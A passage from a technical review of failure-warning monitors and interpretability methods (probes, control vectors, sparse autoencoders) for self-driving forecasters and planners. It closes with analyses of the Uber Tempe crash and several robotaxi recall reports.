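They also dismiss the correlation of −0.13 for distance as not meaningful. But it is as strong as the 0.13 that they interpret as a tendency, so if one deserves an interpretation, both do. The negative correlation means that errors were slightly smaller when attention departed further from the distance-based score.

The guided models also had an advantage in the comparison because they have two sets of weights, learned and combined, and the researchers reported whichever correlated more strongly with the error. The unguided model has only one set. Developers of a real monitor would have to choose the weights beforehand and test that choice on new scenes.

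Part of the 0.23 correlation might come from traffic density and speed rather than attention. Both sets of numbers sum to one, so their total difference can't exceed 2, and $\Delta\alpha$ divides that total by the number of neighbours. $\Delta\alpha$ can therefore reach 1 with two neighbours but only 0.1 with twenty. This makes larger values more likely on emptier roads, where cars may also drive faster and so have larger forecast errors in metres. Comparing scenes with the same number of neighbours and similar speeds would show how much of the correlation remains.

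It seems more likely that unusual attention and large errors both occur in difficult scenes than that the attention causes the errors. If it did, correcting the attention should have reduced them. In the most direct comparison, guidance by DG-SFM left minADE at 0.82 metres, improved minFDE only from 1.49 to 1.46 metres, and worsened brier-minFDE from 2.28 to 2.36. Guidance can also remove the warning signal, because a model that matched the rule everywhere would have a $\Delta\alpha$ of zero whether its forecast was good or bad.

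Some forecast error comes from noise in the recorded trajectories, which no warning method could predict. Baden and colleagues found that 27% of the recorded futures they checked had at least one step that exceeded the physical limits they used for acceleration or curvature. Some vehicles appeared to accelerate at 202 metres per second squared, about twenty times gravity.

### False alarms when serious errors are rare

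Baden and colleagues suggest that a large departure from the rule could prompt a safety driver to intervene. They don't report how many errors such a monitor would catch or how often it would give false alarms, but a rough calculation is possible.

Suppose a vehicle makes 100,000 forecasts, and the worst 1,000 are serious errors. The monitor sounds an alarm for the 5,000 forecasts with the largest $\Delta\alpha$. If $\Delta\alpha$ and the error follow a two-dimensional bell curve, their correlation determines how many of the serious errors are among those 5,000.

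| Correlation | Serious errors caught | False alarms | False alarms per correct one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (alarms at random) | 50 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 0.12 | 91 | 4,909 | 54 |
| 0.23 | 145 | 4,855 | 33 |

At the best reported correlation, the monitor catches almost three times as many serious errors as chance would, but it still misses 855 of the 1,000. To catch half of them, it would have to flag about 27% of all forecasts. A vehicle that forecasts 20 road users ten times a second makes 100,000 forecasts in a little over eight minutes, so the monitor would raise about 27,000 alarms in that time. Many would come in runs because consecutive forecasts are similar, but no safety driver could respond to that many.

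Real errors have a longer tail than a bell curve, and a correlation over all scenes doesn't determine what happens in the worst ones. The monitor could therefore do better or worse than the table suggests. It would do better if departures from the rule were mostly random in ordinary driving but rose sharply before the largest errors. Baden and colleagues could settle this with their data by reporting the share of very large errors that fall among the highest values of $\Delta\alpha$.

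### Saliency maps in cars that steer by camera

Detection rates are much higher for networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) studied PilotNet, a small network of this kind. They used VisualBackProp to produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the camera image that most affect the network. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from these maps. To get enough large errors for training, they made the maps with a weakly trained PilotNet.

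Mohseni and colleagues counted a steering error of more than 5 degrees as unsafe. For steering angles up to 30 degrees, the second network detected 42% of the unsafe errors from saliency maps and 18% from camera images. The figures were 56% and 51% for angles between 30 and 60 degrees, and 68% for both above 60 degrees. The maps therefore helped mainly at small steering angles. The researchers call these results preliminary and don't report a false-alarm rate. A detection rate means little without one, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would detect every unsafe error.

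*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It was built for DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network, running in a driving simulator. For each camera image, the monitor calculates how strongly the steering angle responds to a small change in each pixel, and averages the result over 20 noisy copies of the image. This produces a map of gradients, which Stocco and colleagues call an attention map, although DAVE-2 has no attention layers. The monitor reduces each map to one number, such as the average change since the previous map, and raises an alarm when the number exceeds the level that 95% of normal driving stays below.

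The test set contained 349 failures in which the car left the road. About a third came from bad weather or lighting, and the rest from networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrongly labelled data. The version of ThirdEye that tracks changes between attention maps detected 99% of the failures one to three seconds ahead. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that looks for unusual camera images, detected 86%. But only 44% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct, even though the test contained many more failures than ordinary driving would.

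Two years later, ThirdEye did worse in a comparison by Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024). Tonella and Stocco had both worked on ThirdEye. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* used the same simulator and kinds of failure to test deep ensembles, which are several copies of the network trained from different random starting points. If the copies disagree about the steering angle, the monitor sounds an alarm. The study also tested MC-Dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

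| Monitor | Failures detected | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |

ThirdEye's figures are lower than in 2022 because Grewal and colleagues used each simulation's actual frame rate to measure the time before a failure. Every method's figures are probably optimistic, since the study chose each method's best alarm threshold using the same failures it was evaluated on. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles.

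Both simulator studies describe counting false alarms during normal drives in sunny weather. A monitor that sounded continuously in snow, or whenever a damaged network was driving, would therefore score very well for detecting abnormal conditions, even if it could not detect when the car was about to leave the road.

### Why these results don't carry over to forecasters

A monitor that looks for unusual attention patterns would first have to learn which patterns are normal for each kind of scene. The number and arrangement of road users change from scene to scene, so attention at a junction with four cars can look completely different from attention on a motorway even when both forecasts are good. Unusual saliency maps are easier to spot with a front camera, because the road is always in roughly the same part of the picture and maps from normal driving resemble one another.

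The failures also differ. Fog changes every pixel in a camera image, but it affects a track-based forecaster only indirectly, and may make positions noisier or leave some road users out of the input. Many of the forecaster's worst errors happen in clear weather and familiar scenes, when a driver turns without signalling. The attention map could be the same as if the driver had gone straight on, because the inputs are the same up to the turn.

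ThirdEye's maps also measure something different from a forecaster's encoder attention. ThirdEye's gradients depend on the whole network up to the steering angle, whereas encoder attention doesn't depend on the decoder. Gradient-weighted attention for a chosen mode would be closer to ThirdEye's method, but an engineer would still have to decide which of the six modes to monitor.

### Simpler warnings for forecasters

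Ensembles would be the natural first alternative. Suppose five forecasters trained with different seeds each give a left turn a probability of 0.5. Their forecasts match, and a good planner can prepare for the car to turn or not. If three give the turn 0.9 and two give it 0.1, at least some of them must be badly wrong, but the average is 0.58, close to the 0.5 in the first case. A monitor should therefore measure disagreement between the models separately from the uncertainty within each one. It should also compare manoeuvres or the full predicted distributions instead of numbered modes.

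Grewal and colleagues tested only networks that steer from images and left systems with a separate forecaster to future work, so their detection rates may not hold for such a monitor. An ensemble of five large forecasters also needs about five times as much onboard computation as a single one. Models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If that data contains no examples of a car turning left from a straight-on lane, all five may predict with high confidence that a car making that turn will go straight.

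A check that needs less computation compares each road user's latest movement with what the forecaster predicted a moment earlier. If the movement was unlikely under that prediction, the forecast has already started to go wrong. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) found that this check raises alarms far too often, because most unexpected movements are harmless. If the forecaster predicts that a car will stay in its lane but the car turns away from the self-driving car, the forecast is wrong, but the self-driving car's plan is as safe as before.

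Their own detector flags only surprises that make the plan worse. The planner already assigns a penalty to each possible future, based on factors such as the distance to other road users and the time to a collision. The detector samples a set of futures from the forecast, calculates their penalties, and compares them with the penalty for what then happens. It raises an alarm if the actual penalty ranks among the highest predicted. The comparison takes less than 0.1 milliseconds and identifies the road user responsible.

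Farid and colleagues tested this with Trajectron++ on 2,568 forecasts, which they labelled by looking at plots of predicted and actual paths. Only about 90 (3.5%) contained an error that mattered to the vehicle. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful error higher than a random harmless case. Guessing would give 0.5. The last column is calculated from the other columns and the 3.5% rate.

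| Detector | AUROC | Harmful errors missed | Harmless cases that caused an alarm | False alarms per correct one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan-aware detector | 0.946 | 7.9% | 8.4% | 2.5 |
| Short time to collision | 0.864 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 5.5 |
| Low likelihood of the observed motion | 0.693 | 24.5% | 45.9% | 17 |

Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 for the worst 1% of errors. Attention would then score close to the low-likelihood check and well below a simple time-to-collision rule. The comparison is rough because the data differ and because Baden and colleagues measured minADE, not harm to the plan.

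Even the plan-aware detector would raise about 91 false alarms for every correct one if harmful errors fell to one forecast in a thousand and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. A safety argument that relies on a runtime monitor therefore needs error rates from realistic driving as well as from a test set. It also needs to consider how the vehicle responds to an alarm, because replanning is much less disruptive than braking hard.

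Attention weights are available as soon as the model makes the forecast, whereas the low-likelihood check and the plan-aware detector cannot give a warning until the road user does something unexpected. A warning two seconds earlier could be worth some extra false alarms. However, ensemble disagreement is available just as early.

Developers who want to test attention as a warning also need a better target than minADE. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, identify harmful forecast errors after a drive by calculating regret. They give the vehicle's own planner the other road users' actual movements and work out how likely it would have been to choose each action. Regret is the probability of the best action minus the probability of the one the vehicle took, so a wrong forecast that doesn't affect the vehicle's choice adds no regret. In one simulated scene,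 the vehicle wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would accelerate, began a lane change and collided, for a regret of 0.56. An unnecessary swerve at a junction had a regret of 0.34.

Developers can use regret to label the forecasts that a warning should have caught, but not as the warning itself, because computing it requires the recorded future. They could then train one detector on signals that take little compute, such as time to collision and ensemble disagreement, and a second that also receives $\Delta\alpha$. If the second detector catches more high-regret forecasts on new drives at the same false-alarm rate, attention adds information that the other signals lack.

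## What can be learned from a forecaster's internal representations?

Researchers study a trained model's hidden states, the vectors it produces between its input and its forecast, to find out what it has computed about, for example, an oncoming car. The attention weight on that car doesn't show this, because the weight could be the same whether the model forecasts that the car will pass first or give way. Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, describes studying hidden states as reverse-engineering what a model has learned, as opposed to building rules into it by hand.

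The results can support three different claims about an internal feature. Suppose a forecaster gives a left turn a probability of 0.05, the car turns left, and an engineer suspects a feature that represents traffic blocking the turn. The feature is decodable if its value can be calculated from the hidden state. It is influential if changing it changes forecasts. It is responsible for this failure if its value in this scene kept the probability at 0.05. Researchers have good evidence that some features are decodable and influential, but very little about whether a feature is responsible for a particular failure.

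### Reading a feature with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ as its input and predicts a label that people understand, such as "fast" or "slow":

$$p(c \mid h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)_c$$

Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the forecaster. The probe is this simple so that it can't do much computation of its own. If it predicts the label well on new scenes, the information was already in $h$ in an accessible form.

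*Words in Motion* applied probes to the forecasters Wayformer, HPTR and RedMotion. It classified each agent by type and by the speed (for example, "low" means under 25 km/h), acceleration and direction of its motion. The probes could decode all four features. On Waymo data, RedMotion's probes reached an accuracy of about 0.80 for direction and 0.945 for speed, and did best on agent type.

As a baseline for these figures, a probe that always answered "low" would score about 0.62 on the Waymo examples, because about 62% of them are in the low-speed class. The forecasters also receive speed and acceleration as inputs, so finding speed in the hidden state mostly shows that the network kept that input.

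*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* dealt with this by training a second probe on the raw input and reporting the difference between the two. Its probes had the harder task of predicting which cell of an 8-by-8 grid a neighbouring vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. As the horizon lengthened, the advantage over the raw input held steady or grew slightly for SMART, a forecaster that predicts many agents together, but shrank for a driving policy trained to copy human drivers. The policy's advantage was also much smaller for neighbours that turned or reversed than for those that went straight.

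All of a network's information about a scene comes from its input, so if a probe does better on the network's activations than on the raw input, the network has made the information easier to read. The forecast still may not use it. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of simulated street images that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and probed small models that answer questions about images. In some cases a probe could distinguish the images using the model's activations, but the model still answered the question wrongly. They call this a "cognitive failure", and call it a "perceptual failure" when the probe can't find the information either.

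A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success because, as Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge, the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

### Changing a feature with a control vector

To find out whether a feature affects forecasts, researchers have to change it. *Words in Motion* did this with control vectors. For speed, the researchers collected hidden states from slow and fast agents, paired them, and subtracted one from the other. They then used principal component analysis to find the single direction $v$ that best summarises the differences. While the model runs, they add this direction to the hidden state at every past time step:

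$$h' = h + \tau v$$

The number $\tau$ sets the strength. Vectors for acceleration (from decelerating to accelerating), direction (from left to right) and agent type (from pedestrian to vehicle) were built the same way.

In the best version of the speed vector, setting $\tau$ to −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50%, and the response was nearly linear between −50% and +50%. In one scene, a higher speed also changed the predicted route, and the new route still followed the lanes. The intervention added about 1 millisecond to a 50-millisecond forecast.

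The direction vector clearly influenced the forecast, but its effects were harder to predict from its label. In a scene where a car was turning left, adding the "left" vector made the predicted car accelerate, and adding a strong "right" vector made it stand still. The researchers suggest that the car accelerated because drivers usually speed up as they leave a curve, and that it stood still because the "right" vector cancelled the left turn in its history, making it look stationary. Both explanations are possible, but neither was tested.

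The labels have another problem. The researchers measured the angles between their control vectors:

| Pair of control vectors | Angle |
| --- | --- |
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° |
| Speed and agent type | 10.9° |
| Acceleration and agent type | 6.8° |
| Speed and direction | 122.6° |

The vector that shifts a representation from pedestrian to vehicle is only 6.8° from the one that shifts it from braking to accelerating, whereas two unrelated directions in a 128-dimensional space would usually be about 90° apart. The researchers expected some similarity, because vehicles move faster than pedestrians. But if adding one of these vectors changes a forecast, an engineer can't tell whether the model responded to a different type of agent or just to faster motion.

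The result also depends on which examples form the opposed pairs. When the researchers built the speed vector from moderate and high speeds instead of low and high ones, the correlation between $\tau$ and the change in speed fell from 0.993 to 0.355.

They also used the speed vector to correct an error. They slowed the recorded futures in the Waymo validation data by about half, to imitate a place where people drive more slowly. This raised RedMotion's minADE to 3.27 metres. Setting $\tau$ to −50 lowered it to 1.17 metres, compared with 1.69 at −30 and 1.81 at −70. The forecasts improved a great deal, but the researchers had created the error themselves and knew its size. The speed feature hadn't caused the error, since the model read the agents' past speed correctly and only the futures had changed.

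*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises a related doubt about language models. Different interventions can produce the same behaviour, so a steering vector can have the intended effect without recreating a state the model uses on its own.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Probes and control vectors can only find features that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a long list $z$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list:

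$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in the hidden state that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second sums the activations, which favours descriptions that use few features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

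A sparse autoencoder can separate features that share the same numbers because its training penalizes total activation. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for braking, (0, 1) for turning and (0.7, 0.7) for a nearby pedestrian. The state (0.7, 0.7) could mean a nearby pedestrian, or some braking and some turning. Both descriptions reconstruct the state perfectly, but the pedestrian alone has a total activation of 1, compared with 1.4 for braking and turning together. The penalty therefore favors the pedestrian, even if the car really was braking and turning, because it doesn't take into account how the forecaster uses the state.

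Motzkus and colleagues applied this method to Wayformer-Nano, a Wayformer with half the usual layers and hidden size, which they trained on four public datasets. Their autoencoder reconstructs the encoded scene just before the decoder turns it into paths. It keeps 128 of its 49,152 features active at a time, and 26,999 were active at least once.

Reconstruction isn't perfect, so inserting the autoencoder changes the forecast before anyone edits a feature. The average shift was 0.26 metres, which is small compared with the model's average error of 1.35 metres. But this shift is the distance from the original model's most probable path to the nearest new path. If reconstruction left the paths unchanged but swapped their probabilities, the shift would be zero. For a misranked forecast, an engineer would first have to check that the left turn still has a probability of 0.05 after reconstruction.

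The researchers interpreted features by eye, looking at the scenes that activated each one most. For feature 6958, these all showed the focal vehicle turning left. Feature 7828 seemed to stand for a slight right turn along the lane, and feature 21952 for dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement. Some features had no clear meaning, and feature 23899 responded to a single scenario, which suggests overfitting. Looking only at the strongest examples also leaves out the many scenes where a feature is weakly active and may mean something else.

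The researchers then raised the activation of feature 6958 in randomly chosen scenes. The forecasts shifted towards left turns regardless of the scene, and they changed more than when other features were altered. This is good evidence that the feature influences the forecasts. The researchers also regard it as a safety risk because a small disturbance of the input might activate the feature by accident.

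It isn't evidence that feature 6958 causes wrong left-turn forecasts in ordinary driving. Such evidence would have to show that the feature is active in scenes where the model wrongly predicts a left turn, and that lowering it there corrects the forecast. The researchers also note that a thorough evaluation isn't possible yet because there is no ground truth for the explanations.

*Words in Motion* used sparse autoencoders more narrowly, to refine control vectors for features that the researchers had already chosen. This raised the correlation between $\tau$ and the change in speed only slightly, from 0.988 to 0.993.

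### Switching off features in a driving model

Two studies from 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a path for the self-driving car. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied GTRS and iPAD, which both score candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions and compliance with traffic lights.

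They measured a feature's influence on one of these outputs by replacing its activation $z_i$ with its average over the dataset, $\bar{z}_i$, and recording how much the output $f$ changed:

$$I_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(z) - f(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)})|\,\big]$$

Features that respond to a car ahead affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. This is probably because a close car ahead often means there is a junction, so the model learned to use the car as a sign of a traffic light. An attention map might have highlighted the car, but it couldn't have shown which part of the score the car affected.

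Motzkus and Bernhard also distinguish a feature's activation from its contribution to a chosen path. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active because the car could have turned left, but its contribution to the chosen path, which went straight, was negative. Contribution is more useful than activation for explaining a misranked forecast because it can be calculated separately for each candidate path.

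They then tried to improve the model. One feature lowered several of the outputs, and two others were closely correlated with it. They switched off all three and scored the chosen paths on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark.

| Version of GTRS | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.524 |
| With the chosen autoencoder (256 features) | 0.496 |
| With the chosen autoencoder, three features switched off | 0.593 |
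| With a larger autoencoder (1,024 features), nothing switched off | 0.552 |

The edited model avoided more collisions and stayed in the drivable area more often, with its drivable-area score rising from 0.746 to 0.875. Its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. It therefore drove more cautiously, which raises the overall benchmark score.

In the last row of the table, inserting a larger autoencoder raised the score by 0.028 with no features switched off, so the score can change for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Switching off other groups of three equally influential features would show how much of the improvement depends on these three.

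With the intervention, fewer of the chosen paths left the drivable area, but Motzkus and Bernhard measured its effect only as averages over the dataset. They didn't trace any particular bad path to a feature and show that the feature had caused it. A model that chooses more cautious paths everywhere will also avoid some errors that the three features didn't contribute to.

### Editing the image and the feature

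Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested more directly whether features that respond to the scene also affect the driving. Their planner receives one front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on), then proposes 50 paths and picks one. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features on the vector from which the planner produces its paths.

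Groups of features that tended to be active together identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. As with speed in the forecasters, this result is less impressive because the instruction is one of the planner's inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The instruction and the car's motion, separately and together, accounted for 67%.

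They then edited the images and left the other inputs unchanged. In one scene they turned a green light red, which strongly changed several features and made the planner stop instead of driving on. They made 193 such edits, and also added stop signs and pedestrians to other scenes. They then took the features that responded most to each edit, raised each one directly in unedited scenes, and measured the change in braking.

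If the planner brakes because of a feature that responds to red lights, raising that feature should make the car brake. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Many features that respond to a red light therefore have little effect on braking, or even reduce it.

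They also checked whether each feature's correlation with the planner's output over unedited scenes predicts how the output changes when they raise that feature.

| Planner output | Features whose effect had the expected direction | Correlation between association and effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Curvature of the path | 40.3% | −0.29 |

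Most of the associations for curvature were in the wrong direction, which the researchers attributed to curvature being numerically sensitive. Whatever the reason, an engineer who named a feature "sharp turn" after looking at the scenes that activate it could easily be wrong about what the feature does.

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's choice of path. They left the planner unchanged and trained a small additional network, an adapter, to predict the error in each path's score.

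| Input to the adapter | Reduction in average path error |
| --- | --- |
| Autoencoder features | 3.44% |
| New encoder of the same size, trained for this task | 2.86% |
| The planner's original internal vector | 2.74% |

The best adapter reduced the planner's average error of 1.40 metres by about 5 centimetres. In one selected scene, the corrected planner waited at a red light instead of accelerating into the junction. However, an adapter without the autoencoder achieved 80% of the improvement. It also learned its corrections from recorded drives, so nobody had to know which feature was at fault. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show how the corrected planner would drive.

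### When is a feature responsible for a failure?

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* comes closest to testing whether a model's internal representation is responsible for a failure. In one scene, the self-driving car should continue straight while another vehicle drives alongside it. Probes showed that the model had internally mispredicted the other vehicle's path and that its plan for the self-driving car curved away. When the researchers changed the hidden state to correct the prediction for the other vehicle, the plan straightened.

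This links a particular wrong prediction to a particular bad plan, which none of the autoencoder studies did. However, the researchers read the plan from the hidden state with another probe, and this decoded plan may not match the path that the model would output. The two vehicles were also driving in parallel, so the direction that represents "the neighbour goes straight" may overlap with the one for "I go straight", much as the control vectors for acceleration and agent type did. In that case, the correction could have straightened the plan directly. Making an equally large change to the prediction for an unrelated vehicle would help rule this out.

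The size of an intervention also matters. The table uses invented numbers to continue the example of the left turn that received a probability of 0.05. The feature for blocking traffic has an activation of 3.0 in the failed scene, compared with a usual value of 0.5 in similar scenes where the model ranked the left turn correctly.

| Change in the failed scene | Probability of the left turn |
| --- | --- |
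| None | 0.05 |
| Raise a general left-turn feature far above its usual range | 0.90 |
| Lower the blocking-traffic feature from 3.0 to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Set other, equally active features to their usual values | 0.04 to 0.07 |

Raising the left-turn feature has the largest effect, but it would do the same in almost any scene, so this effect doesn't explain the error here. The blocking-traffic feature is a better candidate because its value was unusual and returning it to normal removes most of the error, while similar changes to other features don't. The engineer still has to examine the input to find out why the value was 3.0.

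To keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error out of such a test, the engineer can add only the effect of the edit to the original hidden state:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ is the edited list of activations. With no edit, the forecast is then exactly the one that failed.

Correcting a failure doesn't identify its cause either. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested a robot that follows spoken-style instructions. When an operator saw the robot fail, the researchers added a vector that makes the model reason before it acts, and the robot recovered in 59.3% of cases. Random vectors, a useful control, produced reasoning at most 3% of the time. But reasoning first could help with many kinds of mistakes, whatever their cause.

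An unchanged forecast can mislead too. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features for a car ahead that carry partly the same information. If an engineer switches off one of them and the forecast stays the same, the others may have supplied the missing information, just as a car can keep waiting for one of two pedestrians after the engineer deletes the other. The engineer would have to switch off the whole group before concluding that the car ahead didn't matter.

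## How would an engineer trace one failed forecast to its cause?

Official documents on crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix each describe a wrong forecast and give some information about its cause. None mentions attention weights, so for each crash we have to ask what the weights would have shown if the forecaster had used attention.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a track history

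On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the vehicle's forecasts.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its class, which supplied a likely goal. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally follow that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as static. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

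| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
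| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. When it classified her the same way for a moment, it predicted that she would follow a lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Each time the classification changed, the software usually restarted its forecast and treated her as stationary.

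By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the delay left the car too little distance to stop. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away and needed at least 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. At 2.6 seconds, it was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42. The NTSB nevertheless gives the probable cause of the crash as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors.

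Attention weights on neighbouring road users would not have exposed the forecasting fault. The forecast was for the pedestrian herself, the missing information was her own past positions, and no other road user made her cross. Attention weights over her past positions might have given a clue, because each time the system reclassified her, all the weight would have fallen on the only position left. But an engineer would have seen in the input log that the earlier positions were missing, without plotting attention.

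After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It then simulated the crash with the new software, which recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But Uber had also changed how the software combined sensor data and how it braked in emergencies, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history. Replaying the log through the old software with only that change would have tested this.

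### A bus in two sections and a pickup towed backwards

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software inferred that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car began to brake too late.

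Attention to neighbours might have helped here. If the forecaster had a separate token for each section of the bus, the rear section's forecast could well have put a large weight on the front section, correctly directing the engineer there. But that weight could be just as large for a bus whose motion the model predicts correctly, since the rear normally follows the front. The mistake was in the estimated motion of the hidden section. The engineer could test this by deleting the hidden section from the input and checking whether the forecaster then predicts that the rear will slow down. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, so replaying the log on the previous release would also have narrowed the search.

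In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck in the middle turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind, and several minutes later another Waymo car did the same, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). In a public statement, Waymo (2024) blamed the wrong forecast on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, but neither document includes the predicted path.

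A car's heading usually predicts where it will go, but this pickup was being towed in a different direction from the one it faced. The heading enters the model through the pickup's own token, so attention weights on its neighbours wouldn't show how the model used it. Even a high weight on the tow truck wouldn't show whether the model had learned that the truck was towing the pickup. An engineer could rotate the pickup's box to face its direction of travel and rerun the model. If the forecast improved, the heading would be the likely cause of the failure. If it didn't, the engineer would examine how the model handles the connection between the two vehicles.

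Lost history and wrong assumptions about movement can therefore involve attention to neighbours. The Tempe fault didn't, and the Phoenix fault probably didn't either, but the bus forecast depended on something that could have been a neighbour's token. These conclusions rely on brief descriptions by the companies. In the official recall reports, Waymo's and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the field for the cause of the defect reads "NR", for "not reported".

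### Other recalls up to late 2026

Lane attention could have pointed an engineer to the likely cause of the failed forecast in an earlier Cruise crash. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across a junction while another car approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane. The software predicted that the other car would turn right, and the Cruise car braked to avoid it. The other car went straight on and hit it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) attributes the prediction to the other car's position in the turn lane. By the friction formula that Bahari and colleagues used for bent roads, a car at 40 mph needs a turning radius of about 47 metres, far more than an ordinary street corner allows. The other car would have had to slow down a lot before turning, so the engineer should also test how the forecast responds to its speed.

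A Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway and stops, while the robotaxi makes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will keep going. Zoox writes that it confirmed the root cause within three days, but the report's cause field only repeats the description of the wrong prediction. The problem occurred only above 40 mph. The robotaxi's speed may have changed the forecast, or it may have left too little time to recover from a wrong one. Rerunning the forecaster on the logged input with a lower speed would distinguish these explanations.

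Avride's recall of August 2026 is harder to classify because *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) cites "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" but doesn't specify whether the forecaster or the planner failed. Avride fixed the problem by restricting lane changes, which can prevent collisions whichever component was at fault. Some other 2026 recalls concern hazards the software failed to recognise, such as the heavy smoke in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

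### A missing right turn

None of these documents works through a diagnosis test by test, so the rest of this section uses an invented scene and numbers. A self-driving vehicle follows a car 25 metres ahead on a main road. The forecaster outputs six paths for the car, all straight ahead at different speeds. The car instead slows and turns right into a side street, forcing the vehicle to brake hard.

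The engineer first identifies the type of failure. This forecaster computes 64 candidate paths, each with a probability, and then selects six. None of the six turns right, so the failure looks like a missing mode rather than a misranked one. The engineer then adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that end in the side street and gets 0.02. The engineer uses this total in all the later tests because it can be measured even when none of the six selected paths turns right.

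If the total had been 0.15, the network would have predicted the turn, but the selection step would have discarded it. The engineer would then fix that step and could skip the search for road users that suppressed the turn.

### Replaying the logged inputs

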